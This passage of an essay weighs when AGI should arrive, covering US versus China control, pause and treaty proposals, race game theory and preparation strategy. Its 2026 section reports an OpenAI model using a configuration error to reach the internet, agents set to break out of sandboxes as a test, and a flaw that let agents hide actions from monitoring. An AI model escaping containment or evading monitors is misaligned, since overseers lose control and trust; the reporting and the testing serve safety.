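*China Derangement Syndrome* collects statements from American AI leaders who assume that a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the clearest reason: dictators today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but AI would remove that limit. This is a serious concern, but an American president with an obedient army of AIs would not need anyone's consent either. The argument favours the United States only if its courts, elections and free press would still restrain the government after AGI.

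Some people outside the United States and China are not convinced that American AGI would be better than Chinese AGI. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, by a citizen of neither country, asks what life would be like for a foreigner under AI controlled by either government. Most people are citizens of neither, and a government that treats its own citizens well may still neglect everyone else. OscarD (2025), in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, supports the United States but wonders whether this is only because he has American friends. Judging by welfare alone, he thinks some of the usual objections to the Chinese Communist Party matter less in the long run than they seem to, but he adds that a future it dominated looks considerably worse to anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake. Mia even sees a possible advantage in Chinese control.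 If AI produced extremely persuasive but false ideologies, a state that controlled information might resist them better than an open society.

A person's answer therefore depends on their moral views and on how well they expect American institutions to hold up. Someone who considers a coup in Washington and permanent one-party rule from Beijing about equally bad has less reason than Mia and Will to fear a late date. The question also matters less to people who are pessimistic about alignment. A Hong Kong commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum points out that which country builds superintelligence matters only if alignment succeeds to some extent. If p is 90 per cent, who controls an aligned AI matters in only one future out of ten.

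### How dangerous are the years in between?

A later date also adds years of state risk. The table's row for other catastrophes gives two estimates, both from January 2026. Mia puts the chance of such a catastrophe over roughly the next century at 3 per cent if the date is 2027, 4 per cent if it is 2035 and 5 per cent if it is 2045. Will's figures are 1.5, 3 and 4.5 per cent. They include disasters that would leave survivors but damage the long-run future, for instance by weakening democracies.

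The best timing depends on how much the risk rises with each year of delay. Mia's figures imply a rise of about 0.1 percentage points a year, and Will's imply between 0.15 and 0.2. The 0.2 per cent in the main example is at the top of their range. At 0.1 per cent, the best wait would be 34 years instead of 27. But both sets of figures are guesses, and they reflect both better defences against pandemics and extra years of danger, so the yearly risk before AGI could be higher than the increase suggests.

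AI short of AGI may already be raising that risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite a 2022 study in which AI predicted new, highly toxic chemicals. Two 2024 studies found that people with a language model did not make significantly better plans for a biological attack than people with only the internet. Those models were much weaker than today's, and by 2025 developers' own tests suggested that newer ones were becoming more useful for such work. An attacker would still need laboratory skills and equipment. AI could also make war more likely if one great power feared that another was about to gain a permanent advantage.

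On the other hand, AI can help researchers detect outbreaks and develop vaccines. The danger has probably increased, but none of this evidence shows by how much. If AI doubled the state risk from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent a year, the best wait in the main example would fall from 27 years to about 21.

The effect of a delay also depends on when it happens. If progress stalls while AI is still of little use to attackers, the extra years carry little more than the usual risks. If it stalls when AI can help design a pathogen but cannot yet help stop one, each year is more dangerous. A slow takeoff could prolong that period. Someone who hopes for a late AGI should therefore hope that the most dangerous abilities also come late, or that defences against them come first.

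## Does hoping for a long timeline mean slowing AI down or planning for a late arrival?

Hoping that AGI comes late does not commit a person to slowing it down or to planning for a late arrival. Technical difficulty would delay everyone equally, but a law or treaty would delay only those who obey it, and someone would have to enforce it. A person who hopes for a late arrival may still have reason to prepare for an early one, because their work may make more difference if AGI comes early.

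In the main example, a ten-year delay raises the chance of a good outcome from 70 to 87 per cent. Suppose a campaign for such a delay either succeeds completely or fails, and that failure lowers the chance to 60 per cent by driving AI research to more careless developers. The campaign is then worthwhile only if it has at least a 37 per cent chance of success. If failure lowered the chance of a good outcome by only one percentage point, a 6 per cent chance of success would be enough. Whether to try to slow AI down therefore depends heavily on how much harm a failed attempt would do.

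### The case for holding back

In his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, argues for what he calls capability restraint because safety research takes time, even if AIs do most of it. Some opponents of restraint accept that in some realistic cases humanity would survive only by slowing down, and he writes that their plan in those cases amounts to dying.

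Like Bostrom, he would stop waiting when the harm from another year's delay outweighs the gain in safety. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 per cent, so for waiting to be worthwhile, the risk from misaligned AI has to fall by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. He expects that rate to be easy to achieve for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

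The same test counts against some supporters of a pause. Carlsmith criticises those who would pause even if the risk from AI were 1 per cent or less, or who want something like a formal proof of safety before anyone resumes. If the total risk from AI were 1 per cent, then by his figure for other catastrophes, ten years of waiting would add about as much risk as eliminating the AI risk would remove.

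He therefore wants governments and companies to "build the brakes" now and use them when the evidence justifies it. Developers would have to show at each new level of capability that the next system was safe enough to build, rather than take one long pause until somebody solved alignment. The standard could change with circumstances, for instance if projects not bound by it were catching up.

He thinks this could work within one country much as aviation safety does. A company would submit its evidence to a regulator, which would approve or reject the next step without building any AI itself. Companies could still compete and keep their methods secret from one another. Regulators already require detailed safety cases in aviation and nuclear power, and he sees no reason to require less of a company whose mistake could kill everyone.

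The value of a delay also depends on what people do with it. Yudkowsky and Soares would use it to make human researchers more intelligent, because they doubt that present-day people can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most biological methods to take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop the technique, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the work. Copying a human brain into a computer would avoid the slowness of biological thought, but he thinks this too is far off without a lot of help from AI. He would rather use the time for automated alignment research, so the restraint he favors has to leave researchers with capable models and plenty of computing power. He rejects the view that people worried about AI should abandon technical work and campaign only for a ban.

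### Does one side's delay gain anything?

The most common objection to restraint is that a rival will carry on. MIRI's treaty proposal accepts that this is true if a country acts alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In the main example, a six-month delay lowers p from 30 to 28.5 per cent, and after that the less cautious side might be ahead.

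In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain why some people want the United States to race. These people think AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who that is, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. The choice then looks like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In the paper's example, both countries get 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each country therefore races, although both would prefer that neither did.

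Carlsmith thinks the danger of extinction can change a country's incentives to race. He imagines a country that sees a 50 per cent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60 per cent chance if its rival does, but only 10 per cent if both hold back. Racing looks sensible if the rival is going to race, but if the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which may outweigh the benefit of winning.

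The table adds numbers to his example. Suppose the country assigns a value of 1 to a future it leads, 0.5 to one its rival leads, and 0.75 to a shared one. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the loser stops.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| **Country races** | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The country does best by copying its rival, so it should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above about 46 per cent. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Two countries can then hold back without being forced to, if each trusts the other enough. But a country that expects its rival to race will race as well, which can lead the rival to race even if it would otherwise have held back.

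The best choice also depends on how much a country fears its rival's values. If it values a future led by the rival less than about 11 per cent as much as one it leads itself, it should race even if the rival holds back, and the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. The race could also be riskier than the table assumes. If the loser finished its superintelligence anyway, and the two projects' risks were independent, humanity would have only a 20 per cent chance of surviving both. Racing would then be worth 0.15, and the country should hold back even if its rival raced.

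Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is against a country's own interests. It leaves less time for caution and so raises the risks of AI takeover, misuse of aligned AI, a war to stop a rival from getting AGI, a collapse of institutions under repeated shocks, and a gradual handover of power to AI. These risks rest on different assumptions, so somebody who dismisses one still has to consider the others. If each of the five had an independent 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23 per cent. The winner might also gain less than it hoped, because AGI may not let one country dominate the rest.

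They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they doubt that any opponent is. A country's own behaviour affects what others do, and announcing a race gives its rivals a reason to join it.

A large lead in AI can be dangerous. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that if America's adversaries see its AI as a severe enough threat, they may take extreme measures to stop it, even if AI could never shift the balance of power as much as they fear. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. This could make the race less frantic without requiring anyone to stop developing AI.

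The people who want to race still have a good reply. A government that doesn't believe misaligned AI is a danger will reject the table's 50 per cent chance of extinction, so it will race whatever its rival does and won't want an agreement either. Carlsmith concedes this, and he thinks the AI safety community has been too reluctant to admit that restraint could help an authoritarian country gain lasting power. Evidence that convinced both governments of the danger would therefore encourage restraint more than a promise from one of them would.

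### What a treaty would have to control

MIRI proposes to end the race by stopping everyone at once. The United States and China would lead a coalition and press other countries to join by offering benefits, such as access to AI infrastructure, and imposing sanctions if necessary. Scher and colleagues expect that without enforcement against third countries, a US-China deal would hold only until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years.

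Besides banning the largest training runs, the treaty would require approval and monitoring for any run above 10²² calculations, a hundredth of the banned level. Nobody could keep AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips by studying sales records and electricity use and talking to whistleblowers. People could keep using existing AI, but the treaty would restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt projects that broke the rules.

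Scher and colleagues admit that their proposal would mean giving up useful technology and America's lead, imposing costs on industry, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors and creating some opportunities for authoritarian rule, but they think the present course is more dangerous overall. They also admit that governments lack the political will for it today, and propose introducing it in stages.

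Better algorithms would be harder to control than chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a run at the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ calculations would after sixteen months achieve what takes four times as much today, which is about what DeepSeek used to train R1. If the leaders paused, a secret project with a tenth of their computing power would catch up in a little over two years:

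log₂(10) × 8 months ≈ 27 months

A project with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. The halving time is uncertain (5 to 14 months), so the first project might need from about a year and a half to four years. A pause would probably slow this progress by leaving researchers with fewer chips for experiments, but AI that does research could speed it up. Inspectors would have trouble finding a small team that worked only on algorithms. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite a treaty against it. Surveillance thorough enough to rule out secret AI research everywhere would be frightening in itself.

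Resuming development after a pause would also be difficult. To show that its next system was safe, an American developer might have to reveal its methods to an international body that employed Chinese inspectors, or inspectors secretly working for China. The United States would expect those methods to reach Chinese laboratories, including any secret ones. A treaty that bans all development avoids this problem but gives countries no agreed way to start again.

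Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably use control over chips to prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years, but he doubts it could do so for decades. A few years would still be worth having for someone who distrusts AI. In the main example, waiting three years raises the chance of a good outcome from 70 to 77 per cent, almost a third of the gain from the best wait, 27 years.

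### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm apart from delaying AGI's benefits. Most would arise if the pause came too early, if people evaded it, if it put AI under military control, or if it never ended.

If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse another one when it would help more. Those who called for it may also lose credibility if no disaster follows. The best reply is that governments may not be able to wait for the ideal moment. *The Closing Window* (2026), a MIRI paper by Scher and colleagues, examines how restraining AI could become harder for governments, for example if AI starts to speed up its own development, chips spread more widely, or more companies learn to make them. Early restraint could therefore mean counting chips and training inspectors now, so that a later pause is possible.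 This would use up less public patience than stopping research immediately.

People may also evade a pause. Developers could move to countries with looser rules or work in secret, and governments could cheat or accuse one another of cheating until the dispute became a conflict. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about enforcement within one country, because governments already ban some kinds of research and the threat of punishment deters most people. He thinks treaties between countries might need to be backed by the threat of cyberattacks or military strikes. Signatories could even agree to build their data centres where others could easily attack them, which would make their promises more believable but also make a war more damaging.

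A pause with an exemption for national security could move AI development from companies to armies. Bostrom expects this would lead to more work on destructive uses, less public oversight, and perhaps less competent work on alignment. It could also make a coup easier. A campaign for a pause might alert governments to AI's military value and so intensify the race. He thinks an international ban on all new frontier systems, with effective inspections, could avoid some of this. However, governments would then have to open military data centres to their rivals, which they might find harder to accept than limits on companies.

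Finally, a pause may become permanent. Bostrom compares the people who would have to end it to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water because the immediate discomfort outweighs the later pleasure. An agency enforcing the pause might also turn into a tool of totalitarian control. Carlsmith suggests dividing its powers among several independent bodies and giving the agreement an expiry date. He also thinks that giving up superintelligence forever would be a serious mistake, but that no pause is likely to last that long.

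These failures are hard to avoid all at once. Strict worldwide enforcement makes evasion less likely, but it leaves no country where work could continue if the pause lasted longer than needed. Looser enforcement keeps that possibility open but gives an advantage to whoever cheats. Someone who fears misaligned AI most therefore has reason to accept the risk of an overlong pause, while someone who mainly fears powerful governments may prefer looser enforcement.

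Even a failed campaign to slow AI can do damage. Bostrom worries that politicians might respond with rules that create paperwork without reducing the danger, that some campaigners might turn violent, or that AI companies might unite against the campaign and push safety researchers aside. He grants that a failed campaign might also do good, for instance by making governments more willing to fund safety research as a milder alternative.

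He prefers a pause in which the leading developer spends its lead on extra precautions. This needs no new agency and ends when a competitor catches up, but the lead is now at most a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, and he thinks it would be less likely to become permanent if officials introduced it for practical reasons than if a mass movement had made the idea of superintelligence shameful. If American and Chinese developers were about equally advanced as they approached dangerous AI, the two governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle. Such a pause would not last the decades that MIRI wants, but it would be less likely to become permanent.

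### What delay looked like in 2026

AI companies began to pause work on their own models in 2026, and OpenAI's case shows how short a pause can be when one company stops alone. In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, less than a month later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

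OpenAI spent the time on containment. It cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before it resumed training. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. This work was useful, but better containment doesn't give an AI better values. It reduces the risk of a model doing harm during training more than the risk of a later superintelligence having goals of its own.

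On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Inspectors for a treaty would need to establish much more than whether such weaknesses had been fixed, and they would have to do it in countries that might want to mislead them.

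OpenAI's pause did not bind its competitors. Anthropic also paused some training in 2026, but Chinese developers kept improving their models. OpenAI lost little by stopping for less than a month. A year-long pause would test its willingness to fall behind much more.

OpenAI also shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Holding back a release protects the public from that model, but it delays AGI only if the company also stops developing stronger ones.

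Some people in the industry wanted a longer and more general slowdown. Employees called for one in July in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei wrote in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that he hoped to gain "an extra year or two". In the main example, that extra time would raise the chance of a good outcome from 70 per cent to between 73 and 75 per cent, if every leading developer slowed down and p fell as fast as the example assumes.

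The American government has refused to slow AI down. Its AI Action Plan, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. Without government support, a slowdown depends on companies, which lose customers and investors if they wait and their rivals don't. Carlsmith thinks political will could change quickly once AI affects more people's lives, citing the Allied effort in the Second World War. The events of 2026 give his view limited support. Companies did stop when their own models escaped control, but only briefly and because of a particular fault.

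### Which arrival date should one prepare for?

People who can't influence when AGI arrives can still choose which arrival date to prepare for. The best choice depends on how likely each date is and on *leverage*, meaning how much good a given effort would do if AGI arrived then. A person may have the most leverage on a timeline that they neither expect nor hope for.

Forethought distinguishes two ways to improve the long-run future. One is to make an AI takeover less likely, and the other is to make the future better if there is no takeover, for example by preventing coups:

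value of preventing takeover = reduction in risk × value of a future without takeover

value of improving the future = improvement in that value × chance of avoiding takeover

On the figures in the last section, p is 30 per cent if AGI comes in 2027 and 5 per cent if it comes in 2045. An improvement to the future would then have a 70 per cent chance of mattering if AGI comes in 2027 and a 95 per cent chance if it comes in 2045, so it would be worth about a third more with the later arrival.

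For this reason, Forethought tentatively advises people who want to improve the future after AGI to focus on timelines of ten years or more. It expects work to prevent a takeover to do the most good on timelines of two to ten years. Researchers and policy specialists who can start now should focus on the early end of that range, and donors on the late end.

If AGI arrives late, people working on AI safety have longer to gather money, recruits and knowledge. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year, which over eight years would make it two to six times as large. Donors might also be able to hire many AI researchers. But governments and other donors would have had time to take up the problem too, and the risk would probably be lower to begin with, so each person would have less left to do. If AGI arrives early, money is hard to spend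 well because new organisations take years to build, while experienced people are scarce and can do a great deal.

By its estimate, a future without takeover is worth up to 50 per cent more if AGI comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. A researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point if AGI comes in 2035 would therefore have more leverage if it comes in 2027, provided she could cut the risk by more than 1.5 points in that case.

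Which date to prepare for also depends on how likely each date is. Suppose someone gives AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 and a 50 per cent chance of arriving in 2035, and her work could cut the risk by one percentage point if it arrives in 2027 but only 0.3 points if it arrives in 2035. If the future is worth 40 per cent more with the later arrival, her work is worth 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 if she prepares for 2027 and 0.5 × 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.21 if she prepares for 2035. She should therefore prepare for 2027, even though she thinks 2035 is twice as likely and would much rather AGI came then.

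The projects also differ. Somebody preparing for 2027 might work out how to use existing safety techniques, while somebody preparing for 2045 might teach school pupils about AI, help a candidate for a minor political office, or build up AI safety research in China. Forethought adds that some of this work can't be left until later, because it takes many years to produce results.

The case for preparing for an early arrival is older than today's short forecasts. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued for it when almost everyone thought AI was much more likely to come late. He gave two main reasons. The first was nearsightedness, meaning that people have a better idea of what will be useful soon than of what will be useful in fifty years. The second was diminishing returns. If AI comes late, many more people will have worked on its safety by then, so one more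 year of work adds less than it would if AI came early, when only people working now could have prepared.

He put these reasons into a simple model. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he assumed, each doubling of the work on it adds about the same chance of solving it, so the value of a little extra work is inversely proportional to the total. This gives

value of early work / value of late work = (chance of early arrival / chance of late arrival) × (relevance of early work / relevance of late work) × (total work if late / total work if early)

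"Early" meant within twenty years, and "late" the fifty years after that. Using the median guesses of a few colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, he got 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. By this estimate, work aimed at an early arrival was worth about three times as much as work aimed at a late one, even though an early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

His second model gave the opposite result. If work done now attracts more people to the field, its benefits keep growing for as long as the field does. The value of further work on each case then depends on how much people have already done on it. The ratio came to 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, which made work for a late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable as work for an early one. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models. People's guesses for the last term in the formula ranged from 1.4 to 30, so one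 person's numbers could reverse another's conclusion.

Forecasts have changed since then. If an early and a late arrival are now equally likely, and his other guesses still hold, work for an early arrival is worth 15 times as much as work for a late one in his first model and three times as much in his second. The other guesses have probably changed too, because far more people now work on the assumption that AGI is near, which makes each additional person doing so less valuable. His "early" period runs until 2035, so it includes most of the two to ten years that Forethought recommends for work on takeover.

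Preparing for the very earliest dates is harder to justify. If AI takes over its own development in 2027, as some forecasters now expect, anybody who begins training in the field today will be too late. People who already have the right skills may still be able to help, but most others can do more good by preparing for the 2030s. The retired teacher who hopes for AGI in 2050 and expects it in 2028 has savings to give but no expertise. If she thinks her forecast has a fair chance of being wrong, she could reasonably fund projects that will produce results around 2035, even though she neither hopes for nor expects AGI then.
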